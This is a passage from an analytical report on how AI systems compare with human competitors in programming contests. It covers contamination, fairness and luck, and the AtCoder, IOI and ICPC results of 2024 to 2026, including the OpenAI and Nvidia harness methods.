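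Nobody can calculate these quantities for a finalist or a language model, and Chollet concedes that it would be impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully. His definition still shows that a contest doesn't measure how efficiently a competitor learned. A finalist may have practised on a few thousand problems, while a large model has trained on much of the world's public code, so humans would probably be far more efficient even if they lost the contest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the puzzles Chollet designed to measure efficiency may themselves measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

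Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when the task is the whole aim, as it is for a company that wants shorter delivery routes. His argument matters when someone infers from a contest win that the system will be good at other work. It was stronger against the game programs of 2019 than it is against language models, which carry some skill from one task to another. OpenAI's models, for example, improved on real software issues as well as contest problems. Evidence of such transfer has to come from tests of AI systems, because what holds for human contest winners may not hold for them.

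### Problems the machine has seen before

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model can get full marks from memory. The parcel problem, for example, is a variant of an exercise that appears in many programming tutorials, so solving it is almost no evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

A test is contaminated when the model's training data includes the test problem itself or a close copy. Practice on other old problems is accepted, and human finalists do a great deal of it. Bean and colleagues warn that contamination becomes more likely when a benchmark reuses questions from human exams. A live contest gives the best protection because its problems are new. For a run on old problems, the reader needs to know when the model's training data ends.

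Chollet wants the tasks to be unknown to the system's developers as well. A developer who has seen last year's problems can adjust the harness until the system does well on them, even if none of them are in the training data. New problems don't fully prevent recall, because a problem setter may unknowingly reuse an old idea. One check is to alter the problem, such as by asking for parcels whose weights differ by the target instead of adding up to it. A model that has understood the method will adapt it, while one recalling an answer may well print the old program.

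### Performance and competence

A contest records an entrant's performance on the day, which can differ from competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, so apparently they know that things fall but lack control of their hands. In a coding contest, a system that finds the right method but prints the answer in the wrong format gets no credit, and neither does a person who finds the method a minute after time runs out.

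Firestone recommends three remedies. Researchers can give machines human limits, as DeepMind did when it restricted how fast AlphaStar could give orders. They can also give people the limits of machines. Image-recognition programs had labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects such as crossword puzzles, which seemed absurd. But when an experiment made people choose from the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Finally, researchers can give each side a version of the task that suits it. In experiments on reward, rats work for water and students for course credit, because the same reward would not suit both.

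People can also hold machines to a standard that humans don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". For example, someone might dismiss a coding system because its programs sometimes fail hidden tests, without checking how often the finalists' programs fail them.

### Seven kinds of fairness

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a game between a human and a machine can be unfair. All seven have counterparts in coding.

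| Dimension | In a game | In a coding contest |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether both sides see the same screen | Whether both read the same statement, including any diagrams |
| Output | Reaction speed and precision | Typing and submission speed |
| Experience | Time spent playing | Past problems practised, and months of preparation |
| Knowledge | Opening books and stored tables | Code libraries, notes and internet access |
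| Compute | Processing power, energy and money | Parallel attempts, processors, electricity and cost |
| Psychological | Fear and fatigue | Nerves, and tiredness in the final hours |
| Common sense | Knowing that dragons are dangerous | Knowing what the statement leaves unsaid about parcels and vans |

Input matters less in coding contests than in video games, since problem statements are mostly text. Typing speed matters little in algorithm contests and more in heuristic ones. Organisers can easily limit submissions, as the IOI does.

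Parallel attempts can make a big difference to a model's result. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. If it makes a thousand independent attempts, it is almost certain to produce at least one correct program. If it can submit 50 of them and picks at random, it has about a 40% chance of success, and a good selection method can raise that a lot. A person can make only one attempt at a time. Facts about programming don't determine whether the system counts as one contestant or a thousand, so the organisers have to decide.

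Energy use is hard to compare. Nvidia's team used up to 760 processors for its IOI run. Processors of this kind draw more than a kilowatt each, so 760 of them at full power for five hours would use about 4,000 kilowatt-hours or more. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts and would use 0.1 kilowatt-hours in the same time. But these figures leave out the energy used by the contestant's body, by years of schooling, and by the model's training. Canaan and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the energy a person spends on a game from the energy they spend on everything else.

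Comparisons of the resources that AI systems and humans use depend heavily on what is counted. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* estimates that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page of text than human writers do. A harness that makes a thousand attempts at each problem could cancel most or all of an advantage of that size. Money is easier to count than emissions, and it matters more to anyone considering using the system instead of a programmer.

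Each side has advantages in preparation. A company can spend months tuning a system for one event and train it on every old problem the organiser has published. The finalists have years of practice and understand ordinary language and objects without special effort.

### Why equality is the wrong requirement

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial opponent essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a lifetime of human experience. Their best argument concerns two ways organisers could try to make the sides equal. Organisers could give the person everything the machine has, first its stored tables and then its search, but the person would soon be entering moves chosen by the machine's algorithm. Or they could remove the machine's advantages one by one, but each advantage is only calculation when examined closely, so a strict enough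 critic could remove them all and never credit a machine with anything. In coding, the first approach would end with a finalist submitting programs from OpenAI's harness, and the second with a model that is not allowed to remember any code.

That argument is right, but it doesn't make contests worthless, and Canaan and colleagues don't say it does. Contests between people are unequal too. Sports limit some inequalities through weight classes and drug bans, but they treat differences in knowledge, calculation and nerve as part of a player's skill.

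A contest needs a clear question and conditions that suit it. If the question is whether a company can produce better programs than the finalists in ten hours, there is no reason to limit its processors. If it is whether the system would be cheaper than a person, the company must record what it spent. If it is whether the model finds better ideas, the model should make one attempt at a time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that using the same procedure on both sides is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. The organisers should state the question before the contest, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that fits the result.

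### What chance can do in a short match

A result can also be partly luck. Suppose two equally strong players draw half their games and each win a quarter. Each game then works like two tosses of a fair coin, where two heads are a win for the first player, two tails are a loss, and one of each is a draw. A six-game match is twelve tosses, which have 4,096 equally likely outcomes. The match is tied in the 924 outcomes with exactly six heads. Each player wins by at least one point in 1,586 of the others, a probability of about 39%.

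Deep Blue beat Kasparov by one point in 1997, with three of the six games drawn. A clearly stronger player, who wins 35% of games, draws half and loses 15%, would win such a match about 67% of the time and lose it about 15% of the time. That player is only about 1.7 times as likely to win the match as an evenly matched player, so the result is only weak evidence that Deep Blue was stronger.

The calculation assumes that the odds are the same in every game and that no game affects the next. Neither assumption was quite true in 1997, when IBM altered its program between games and Kasparov was demoralized by the end. If one loss makes another more likely, one-sided scores become more common between equally strong players, and winning a match is even weaker evidence that the winner is stronger.

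### One machine against twelve finalists

If an AI system and AtCoder's twelve finalists were all equally good, and every order of finish were equally likely, the AI would come first in 1 contest out of 13, or about 8%. It would beat a single equally good champion half the time, so first place in the larger field is much harder to explain by luck. The AI would come second or better in 2 contests out of 13, or about 15%. OpenAI's system came second in the 2025 heuristic final.

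Every order is equally likely if the thirteen entrants perform independently and have the same spread of good and bad days. These assumptions are less plausible in a heuristic final because it consists of a single problem. In a contest with five problems, an entrant poorly suited to one can recover on the others, but in a heuristic final the choice of problem may decide the result. Suppose simulated annealing suits a third of problems, and a system comes first on those and last on the rest. It would win a third of finals despite an average placing of ninth.

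The finalists' results may also be correlated, since they have practised on the same old problems and know the same techniques. A problem that suits one of them may suit them all. In the extreme case, the machine finishes either ahead of all twelve or behind all twelve, depending on the problem. A machine equal to them overall would then come first half the time instead of once in thirteen contests. Its actual chance is presumably somewhere between those two figures, and the result of one final cannot show where.

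It is also harder to outscore everyone in a single contest than to be better than each of them on average. Suppose twelve finalists are equally good and their scores vary independently and normally around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, while a machine always scores 110. The machine beats any particular finalist in 84% of contests but beats all twelve in only 13%, because someone usually has an excellent day and the top human score averages about 116. The number of people who enter therefore matters nearly as much as how good they are. A harness that makes a thousand attempts has the same advantage as a large field of humans, provided it can tell which attempt is best.

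### Order without distance

A win ranks the entrants but does not show how far apart they are. In the 2026 algorithm final, a single problem was worth up to 2,500 points. If one contestant solved it two minutes before the end and another two minutes after, only the first would score, although they were four minutes apart in a contest lasting hours.

Scores in a heuristic contest look more like distances between competitors. In the delivery example, the winner's routes averaged 412 kilometres and the runner-up's 418, a difference of about 1.4%. If ten other finalists were all between 418 and 419, the winner probably found something that everyone else missed, but if they ranged from 418 to 600, the top two were practically level. The gap also applies only to that problem, because a kilometre saved on deliveries has no fixed equivalent in a factory scheduling problem. Estimating how far apart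 two competitors are in general requires many results against opponents of known strength.

A contest can be too easy to measure the gap in skill between an AI system and the best human. If the system solves every problem in an algorithm contest and the best human solves all but one, the system might be slightly better or vastly better, and it would take harder problems to tell which.

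## The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has entered three finals at AtCoder's championship in Tokyo, all as exhibition matches. Its system finished second in the first final and won the other two.

| | Heuristic, 2025 | Heuristic, 2026 | Algorithm, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 hours in one day | Two days, with no submissions overnight | 7 hours |
| Problems | One | One | Five |
| Result | Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI by about 9.5% | OpenAI won by a wide margin | OpenAI won by 8,300 points to 4,300 |

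### The robot problem of 2025

The 2025 final ran from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on 16 July, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). In the problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*, there were 10 to 100 robots on a 30-by-30 grid, each with its own destination. Contestants had to write a program that moved every robot to its destination in as few commands as possible.

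A command moves either one robot or a whole group by one cell. A robot stays where it is if a wall or another robot blocks its way. Before the first command, the program can divide the robots into groups and add any number of walls, but it can't change the groups or walls afterwards.

The obvious program moves each robot separately. Since the destinations are random, the average robot has to travel about 20 cells, so a typical map with 55 robots takes at least about 1,100 commands. Moving robots in groups takes far fewer commands, but on an open grid a group command moves every robot in the group the same distance in the same direction, which is little use when the robots have different destinations.

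Walls solve this by stopping some robots while others keep moving. Suppose two robots stand in different rows, and one must go three cells to the right and the other only one. With a wall just beyond the second robot's destination, three group commands move both robots into place, while separate commands would take four. With a hundred robots, walls can eliminate far more commands, but a wall that stops one robot in the right place may block five others. The grid has 1,740 places for a wall, which allows roughly 10<sup>524</sup> layouts.

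A submitted program had two seconds for each map. Its result was the number of commands it used, plus 100 for every cell by which a robot missed its destination. AtCoder then divided the lowest result any entrant achieved on that map by the program's result and multiplied by a billion. If the lowest result was 200, a program with a result of 250 earned 800 million points. The final ranking used 2,000 maps, so a program with the lowest result on every map would have scored two trillion.

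Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and OpenAI's system 1,654,675,725,406, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Dębiak's score was about 9.5% higher. He averaged 91% of the maximum and OpenAI 83%, which corresponds to about 221 and 242 commands on a map where the best program needed 200. Dębiak's 91% average also means that some other program did better than his on many of the maps.

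Reports differ on how many people took part. Understanding AI wrote that Dębiak beat 11 other humans as well as the model, which makes twelve human finalists. Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes a field of twelve in which the model finished ahead of ten other humans, which makes eleven human finalists. AtCoder normally invites twelve people to each division, so the higher figure is probably right unless someone didn't turn up. On either count, OpenAI's system outscored every human finalist except Dębiak.

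### Why Dębiak won

OpenAI's system led for most of the day. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reported that the system started strongly, briefly lost the lead, caught up, and fell behind Dębiak at the last moment. The leaderboard is only a rough guide to who was ahead at any time. It scored each entrant's latest submission on 50 maps, so a finalist could hold back a better program until the evening.

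Dębiak thought ten hours was too short to write a program that planned the groups, routes and walls together. So he put all the robots into one group, sent them along a fixed route, and had his program concentrate on improving the wall layout. At the end it moved any stragglers one by one, as 홍 reported in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (2026), a profile in a South Korean newspaper. This approach rules out a huge number of possible solutions, probably including the best ones on many maps, but it lets the program use its two seconds on a single kind of change.

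Dębiak also preferred simple methods for a practical reason: they are quick to write, test and revise, so a contestant loses less time if the idea turns out to be wrong. He recalled that other finalists covered several sheets of paper with calculations while he had one sheet with a few doodles. He credited this to intuition built up over about twenty years of contests.

Yoichi Iwata, who ran the contest, also thought the choice of method had decided the result. He praised Dębiak's approach in Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* and said that the AI was excellent at raw optimisation but "fell short of human creativity".

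That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single contest problem. If wall layouts had mattered less on these maps, the same decision to simplify might have lost Dębiak the title, and people would have called it unambitious. Dębiak warned against drawing firm conclusions from one contest, and he considered the AI's ability to try many changes at once a real strength.

Dębiak was also exhausted. He had slept about ten hours in three days and described himself as "barely alive" by the end. He might have won by more if he had been rested. He had once worked at OpenAI, the company that made his opponent, on its *Dota 2* system.

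### A two-day final in 2026

For 2026, AtCoder extended the heuristic final to two days and doubled the first prize to a million yen. It also added a Humanity Prevails Award of 600,000 yen in each division for a participant who finished first and beat the AI. The name evidently came from Dębiak's post after the 2025 final, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)".

The organisers also chose a problem designed to help humans succeed, according to Understanding AI. Given what Iwata had said the year before, they would naturally have chosen one where a new idea helps more than hours of tuning.

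Dębiak, who watched the 2026 final, wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". He told Understanding AI he guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

An estimate in days is more informative than a percentage of points, because points on different heuristic problems are not comparable. If he was right, the finalists would have needed at least twice as long as they had. But people usually improve most early in a heuristic contest and then progress slowly, so a gap of several days may mean only a modest difference in solution quality.

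The twelve people in the 2026 final were strong competitors. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) includes terry_u16, the official runner-up of 2025, and montplusa, who came fifth that year. Another finalist, nikaj, gave his aim as "Not letting AI win". Dębiak was not on the list, so OpenAI's system had no rematch with the only person who had beaten it. The top qualifier was also missing, since the list runs from second to thirteenth place in the qualifying ranking. Given the margin, it is doubtful that either would have changed the result.

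The overnight break is a more serious complication. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 22:00 on the first day and 08:00 on the second. The contest page does not specify what entrants could do during those hours, so they may have been free to keep working. Nine of the finalists had told AtCoder how long they usually sleep, with answers ranging from six to ten hours. If OpenAI's system, which doesn't need sleep, kept running overnight, it gained up to ten hours, the length of the entire 2025 final, on anyone who went to bed.

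A night's work might explain much of the margin, because a system that tests many ideas in parallel could do as much in ten hours as one person does in several days. OpenAI or AtCoder could settle this by publishing the score of the last program the system submitted before 22:00, next to the best human score at the end of the second day.

### Stuck on D and E

OpenAI's models were not good enough to compete in the algorithm division in 2025, according to Understanding AI. In 2026 the company entered that division the day after the heuristic final ended. The contest lasted seven hours and had five problems, A to E, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points.

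OpenAI's system solved all five problems, for the maximum score of 8,300. The best human scored 4,300, and no human solved C or E, as The Decoder reported. A score of 4,300 without those two problems requires solving A, B and D. The Decoder calls the runner-up "tour1st". This is apparently tourist, the handle of former ICPC champion Gennady Korotkevich, and AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026) lists tourist as the top qualifier.

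The outcome was uncertain for the first few hours, though the score doesn't show it. OpenAI's system quickly solved A, B and C, which gave it 3,300 points. Two hours into the contest, it had made several failed attempts at D and E, but no human had yet solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours and E some time later.

If it had solved neither D nor E, it would have finished with 3,300 points, behind the runner-up's 4,300. D alone brought it to 5,800, more than any human scored, and E widened the lead. First place therefore depended on one very hard problem that at least one person also solved.

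The scoring rules suited a system that keeps trying. Wrong attempts affect only the order of entrants with equal points, so OpenAI's failed attempts at D and E did not lower its score. The same rule applied to people, but a person who spends two hours on D has two fewer hours for C, while a system can work on both at once.

This may explain an oddity in the results. AtCoder valued C at 1,500 points and D at 2,500, so the organisers presumably expected C to be easier. The results of OpenAI's system fit that expectation, since it solved C quickly and needed about three hours for D. But at least one human solved D, while none solved C. Perhaps C needed an idea that was easier for the model to find than for the humans. It's also possible that the strongest finalists skipped C to work on D because it was worth more points.

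Dębiak, who followed the match on X, thought the delay on D was the interesting part. He believed AI had moved past the stage where it either finds a correct solution quickly or is completely helpless. A system still at that stage would have gained almost nothing from the last six hours of a seven-hour contest.

### Borys Minaiev's account of the system

Most public information about the 2026 algorithm entry comes from OpenAI's Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion. He spoke on the livestream while the system was still working on problem E, and The Decoder summarised his remarks.

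Minaiev had expected the system to solve every problem. In tests on earlier contests it typically did so in under an hour, but D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. Even if the solutions to the earlier contests were in the system's training data, that can't fully explain its speed on them, because it solved A, B and C about as quickly and those problems were new in 2026.

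He described the model as comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release that week. So the winning model was apparently not far ahead of what the public could use. But anyone who bought access to GPT-5.6 would still have lacked the harness and probably the budget.

The harness was a small program built to increase test-time compute. Its size doesn't indicate how much computation was used, because a fifty-line program can start ten attempts at a problem or ten thousand.

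The system also had no internet access, so it could not have found a discussion of a similar problem online during the contest. It did not need the internet for standard methods, which a model of this kind will have learned in training.

### The same judge, but different computers

According to heise, all participants in the 2025 final "worked on identical hardware provided by AtCoder", which is true in one sense but almost certainly false in another.

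AtCoder's judge ran every submitted program under the same limits, whether a person or a model had written it. In 2025 each program had two seconds and 1,024 mebibytes of memory per map. OpenAI therefore could not win by running its program on a faster machine. The entrants also had the same problem, hours, hidden tests and five-minute wait between submissions.

To write a program, a large reasoning model runs on specialised processors in a data centre, sometimes hundreds at once, whereas a person uses a workstation. No rule on AtCoder's contest pages limits how many processors a company may use for this.

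Extra computers are especially useful in a heuristic contest, because contestants need to test each version of a program on many maps to see whether a change has helped. In 2025, AtCoder gave everyone the software that generated the maps, so contestants could test privately. A trial on 1,000 maps at two seconds each takes 33 minutes if the maps run one after another, about four minutes on a computer that runs eight at a time, and two seconds on a thousand processors. The wait between submissions limited each entrant to about 120 submissions in ten hours, but it did not limit private trials.

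OpenAI does not appear to have published how many processors it used in any of the three finals, how many attempts it ran in parallel, or what the runs cost. In 2025 it did not reveal which model it entered, though heise relayed a report that the model was comparable to o3. The Decoder reported that the model worked for the full ten hours without human help.

Reports also differ on how specialised the 2025 entry was. GovTech called it a custom model and heise a specially adapted one, but OpenAI has stressed that it does not train its systems specifically for each competition. Both accounts could be true if the company used a general model and adapted only the harness to AtCoder.

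The finals show that OpenAI, which also sponsored the event, could produce better programs than the finalists in the time allowed, but because of these gaps they can't show whether its system was a cheaper way to get good programs than hiring the finalists.

### How much changed in a year

AI lost the 2025 heuristic final and won the 2026 one, but the two results are not directly comparable because the model, the problem, the length of the contest and several of the finalists had all changed. The 2026 algorithm final has no earlier AI result to compare it with, and the organisers had also changed its format. The 2025 algorithm final lasted five hours and its hardest problem was worth 2,000 points, according to the announcement on Codeforces.

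The change in rank is also smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's system had already outscored all but one of the finalists in 2025, and that finalist, Dębiak, did not compete in 2026. The margin changed more. Dębiak beat the system by about 9.5% in 2025, and a year later he thought people would need days to catch up with it.

Most of the changes to the heuristic format should have helped the humans, who had more time and a problem chosen with them in mind. The results of Sakana AI's agent suggest that more time favoured people, at least in 2025. The overnight break is the one change that may have favoured the machine. OpenAI's system did much better under mostly harder conditions, which is good evidence that it had improved a lot, though we can't tell from this by how much.

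Luck is not a convincing alternative explanation. A heuristic final has only one problem, so the system could have placed first because that problem happened to suit it, but the next day it also got a perfect score on five quite different problems.

Minaiev, an OpenAI employee, said during a broadcast that six months earlier OpenAI would not have been able to solve most of the problems in the algorithm final. This is a more direct comparison than one between the two years' results because the problems are the same, but it is his judgement and not a measured result. OpenAI could measure the difference by running its 2025 system on the 2026 problems with the same amount of computation. Running the newer system on the robot problem would be much less useful because Dębiak published an account of his solution after the contest.

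### Whether people can win again

At the 2026 award ceremony, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards. Understanding AI, which reported the awards, doubts that people will again have a realistic chance of winning.

There are good reasons for this view. OpenAI won in both formats, one of which used a problem meant to favour its opponents, and its model was about as strong as one it was about to sell. Sakana AI's agent has also won an open heuristic contest. Models improve every few months, unlike the best human competitors.

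People might still win an occasional final if the problem suits them. Organisers could make the contest more even by limiting the computation an AI entrant may use. But in chess, a mobile phone was soon powerful enough to beat top players, which suggests that such a limit would work for only a few years.

A more cautious reading is that the result applies to this contest format and is weak evidence about programming in general. Understanding AI wrote just below its headline that human programmers are not obsolete yet. Dębiak told the Polish news agency PAP that even if AI eventually writes all the code, people will still have to decide what to build and what it should do.

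The robot problem shows what he meant. AtCoder had already decided what counted as a command, set a scoring rule that made a robot one cell from its destination as bad as 100 extra commands, and supplied unlimited test maps. In a real warehouse, somebody has to work out whether a late robot matters more than a blocked aisle, and may learn only months later that the answer was wrong. Someone has to settle such questions before an AI system can run a thousand trials a minute.

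These two readings are compatible, because one is about contests and the other is about work outside them. But the 2026 results count against one version of the cautious reading, which is that AI systems are good at tuning programs but people have better ideas. Iwata's explanation in 2025 was close to this. AtCoder's algorithm problems require much thought and little code, and OpenAI's system solved two that none of the twelve finalists solved. If people keep an advantage in ordinary programming work, it is probably in deciding what the problem is, which AtCoder does for the contestants.

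## AI systems on the problems of the student championships

AtCoder's finals compare an AI system with about a dozen people. The student championships have much larger fields, with 330 school pupils at the 2025 IOI and 139 university teams at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. Both organisers publish scores for each problem, so anyone can work out where an AI system would have finished.

At the IOI, the leading AI result went from the middle of the field to above the top of it in two years.

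| Year | System | Score out of 600 | Gold threshold | Place among the contestants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI, specialised | 213 | About 360 | 49th percentile |
| 2025 | OpenAI, general models | 533.29 | 438.3 | Sixth |
| 2026 | Nvidia, specialised | 535.4 | 361.12 | Above first place |

### OpenAI at the IOI in 2024 and 2025

For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI gave its o1 reasoning model extra training on hard programming problems and ran it inside a large harness. The system had the same limits as the contestants, ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. It scored in the 49th percentile and just missed a bronze medal, since half of IOI contestants receive a medal.

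When OpenAI relaxed the limit from 50 to 10,000 submissions per problem, the same system's score rose from 213, which earned no medal, to 362.14, slightly above the gold threshold. The 50-submission limit is the main obstacle for a system that has already written thousands of programs, but it hardly affects pupils, who have to think of a change before each new submission and will rarely need 50.

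The score of 362 is not a fair measure of the system's ability, though. With 10,000 submissions, the official judge separates the good programs from the bad ones, which a contestant is supposed to do mostly alone.

OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 395.64 points on the same problems with only 50 submissions in a run after the event, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. OpenAI searched the training data for the problems and found none, which addresses the most obvious objection, that o3 had already seen them. But a developer who runs a system on old problems can also try several versions and publish the best result, which isn't possible in a live contest.

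In 2025 OpenAI entered the IOI's online track for AI systems and finished behind only five of the 330 pupils. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reported that the company had not trained a model for the event this time, but used several general-purpose models, including one that had just reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad. A light harness chose which solutions to submit, using another model and a simple rule. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that within a year the model alone might do better than any harness his team could build.

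OpenAI's system outscored 98% of the field, but its scores on individual problems show weaknesses that many of the pupils it beat did not share. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* lists these scores beside those of some pupils. The system got full marks on three of the six problems, 93 on a fourth, and 75.29 and 65 on the others. The winner, Hengxi Liu, got full marks on five and 91.23 on the other. The top silver medallist finished almost 100 points below OpenAI's system but beat it on two problems.

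OpenAI has not published how much computation its 2025 entry used or exactly how it chose its submissions. Nvidia's detailed description of its own methods is the best available guide to how a system uses thousands of attempts to win a medal.

### GenCluster

Nvidia's first method, GenCluster, begins much like OpenAI's 2024 harness. Nvidia applied it to the 2025 IOI problems after the contest, using gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks, 195,000 in all. GenCluster then grouped the programs by their outputs on 100 generated test inputs.

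The new part is a tournament between the groups. The harness takes the program in each group that the model reasoned about for longest and compares it with those from ten other groups chosen at random. In each comparison, the model reads the problem and both programs and picks the better one. The harness ranks the groups by wins, then submits programs from the top groups, hardest subtask first, as OpenAI's harness did.

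This method scored 446.75, enough for a gold medal. Choosing 50 submissions at random from the same programs scored 300.10, and choosing from the largest groups did no better, at 299.87. Agreement is often a sign of correctness, but on a very hard problem nearly all the programs are wrong, and many are wrong in the same way. If 4,000 of the 5,000 parcel programs stored the count in a 32-bit integer, the programs in the largest group would all have that fault.

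Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning did worst of all, at 277.36, though OpenAI had used almost the same rule for o3. Long reasoning seems useful only for choosing among programs that already behave alike. When programs behave differently, it may mean that the model was confused.

GenCluster's tournament ranks groups of programs well, but far from perfectly. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program belonged to one of the 50 highest-ranked groups. But each problem allows only 50 submissions, shared among its two to twelve subtasks, so a program in the fortieth group may never reach the judge.

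The method also takes a lot of computation. Writing the programs used about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), roughly the length of 50,000 novels. The tournament used about as many again.

### GenCorrect

GenCluster uses the judge's replies mainly to decide when to stop. GenCorrect, which Nvidia used in 2026, gives the judge's replies back to the model and divides the 50 submissions for each problem into five rounds of ten.

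In the first round, the model writes 200 programs from the problem statement alone. The harness discards those that don't compile and chooses ten of the rest to submit. It starts with one that looks complete, adds the program whose text is least like it, then the one least like either of those, and so on until it has ten. Each remaining program joins the group of the chosen program it most resembles, and the harness submits the most complete-looking member of each group. It doesn't test whether these programs are correct, because the aim is to submit ten different ideas and use the judge to determine which ones work.

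The judge returns a score for each subtask. On the parcel problem, some programs might earn the 30 points for a thousand parcels while none earns the 70 for a million. The harness puts the best score on each subtask into the next prompt, along with a few earlier programs that did well overall or came closest on the unsolved part. The instructions are to pick one subtask that still lacks full marks and concentrate on it. The model can borrow from the old programs or ignore them.

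On the 2025 problems, the larger of Nvidia's two models averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. It used at most 6,000 programs, compared with GenCluster's 195,000. The comparison somewhat favors GenCorrect, because it also used a different, specially trained model. Ficek and colleagues had collected 22,000 contest problems and trained the model on nearly half a million worked attempts at them by another model. Still, the large gain from the first round to the last suggests that a few informative replies from a judge can replace many attempts made without feedback.

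A student similarly submits a program, sees which subtasks failed, and thinks again, but Nvidia's system has up to 200 new programs to choose from each time.

### Nvidia's result at the 2026 IOI

For the live run, Ficek and colleagues changed the fifth round. The model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem instead of 200, along with test inputs and a scoring script, and the harness submitted the ten programs that did best on those tests. Over the five rounds, the model wrote 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest.

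The system scored 535.4, which was 174 points above the gold threshold and 37 above the top student, Xu Qiwen. Ficek and colleagues believe it was the first AI system to outscore every human contestant on a set of IOI problems.

They then ran the standard version of GenCorrect five more times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run scored below Xu's 498.27. The runs differed by up to 51 points, more than the live run's winning margin. A repeat of the contest would probably, but not certainly, have the same winner. The live score is also within the range of the standard runs, so it is unclear whether the larger fifth round helped.

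The two most recent IOIs also show how much a rank depends on the year. OpenAI's 533.29 points came sixth in 2025, while Nvidia's 535.4 would have come first in 2026, when the gold threshold was 77 points lower and the winning score 93 points lower. Nvidia's standard method scored 502 on the 2025 problems, 89 points behind the best pupil, and about 522 on the 2026 problems, 23 points ahead of the best pupil. The model may not have been identical in the two cases, but most of the change came from pupils' lower scores, so the 2026 problems were evidently harder for people but no harder for Nvidia's system.

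Nvidia's run was unofficial and unsupervised, so the score does not appear in the rankings. But the team ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, on the contest's own submission platform and without internet access, which practically rules out contamination. The public has to rely on Nvidia for the rest, such as whether any of its staff stepped in during the ten hours. There is no sign that they did, but an observer from the IOI could easily have confirmed that they didn't.

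The company disclosed its peak use of 760 processors but not the total processor hours or the price. Ficek and colleagues themselves describe the run as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

Neither OpenAI, which entered in both previous years, nor any other company appears to have published a result for the 2026 IOI, so Brown's prediction about harnesses has not been directly tested there. One small experiment suggests that harnesses still mattered in 2026, at least for models at ordinary settings. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 three past IOI tasks at medium reasoning effort, with one submission per attempt and no feedback. The model had an advantage over human contestants on only one of the three. It scored lower on the 2024 task than on the 2022 task, and lower still on the 2025 task.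 Contamination could explain this decline, since older problems have had longer to spread online, but three tasks are too few to rule out a difference in difficulty.

### Twelve problems in Baku

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September, teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, and a system based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

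According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison (2025), the company used both GPT-5, which was already on sale, and an experimental reasoning model to write programs. The experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, all on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest problem on the ninth attempt.

Rohaninejad stressed that the system had no "bespoke test-time harness". It still needed a harness in the ordinary sense, to run two models and pass the programs from both to one of them for a decision. He presumably meant that OpenAI had not built one specially for the ICPC, though it had built one for the IOI a year earlier.

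### Why Gemini would have come second

The ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by time. A team's time is the sum, over its solved problems, of the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus the 20-minute penalties.

The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) shows, for example, that the University of Tokyo solved ten problems, the first after 17 minutes and the last after 271. The ten times add up to 1,096 minutes. One problem took two attempts, which added 20 minutes and brought the total to 1,116.

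| | Problems solved | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,478 |
| Gemini | 10 | 677 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,116 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 1,425 |
| Tsinghua University | 9 | 865 |

Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, with ties broken by time. St. Petersburg solved eleven problems and Gemini ten, so St. Petersburg ranked higher even though Gemini's time was less than half as long. Gemini's time put it ahead of the two other teams that solved ten, and so in second place. OpenAI solved twelve, more than any team, so its eight rejected submissions did not affect its rank.

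Gemini very nearly placed first against the human teams. St. Petersburg solved its eleventh problem at minute 298 of 300, on the third attempt. Without that solution, the team would have had ten problems and a time of 1,140 minutes, behind both Gemini and Tokyo.

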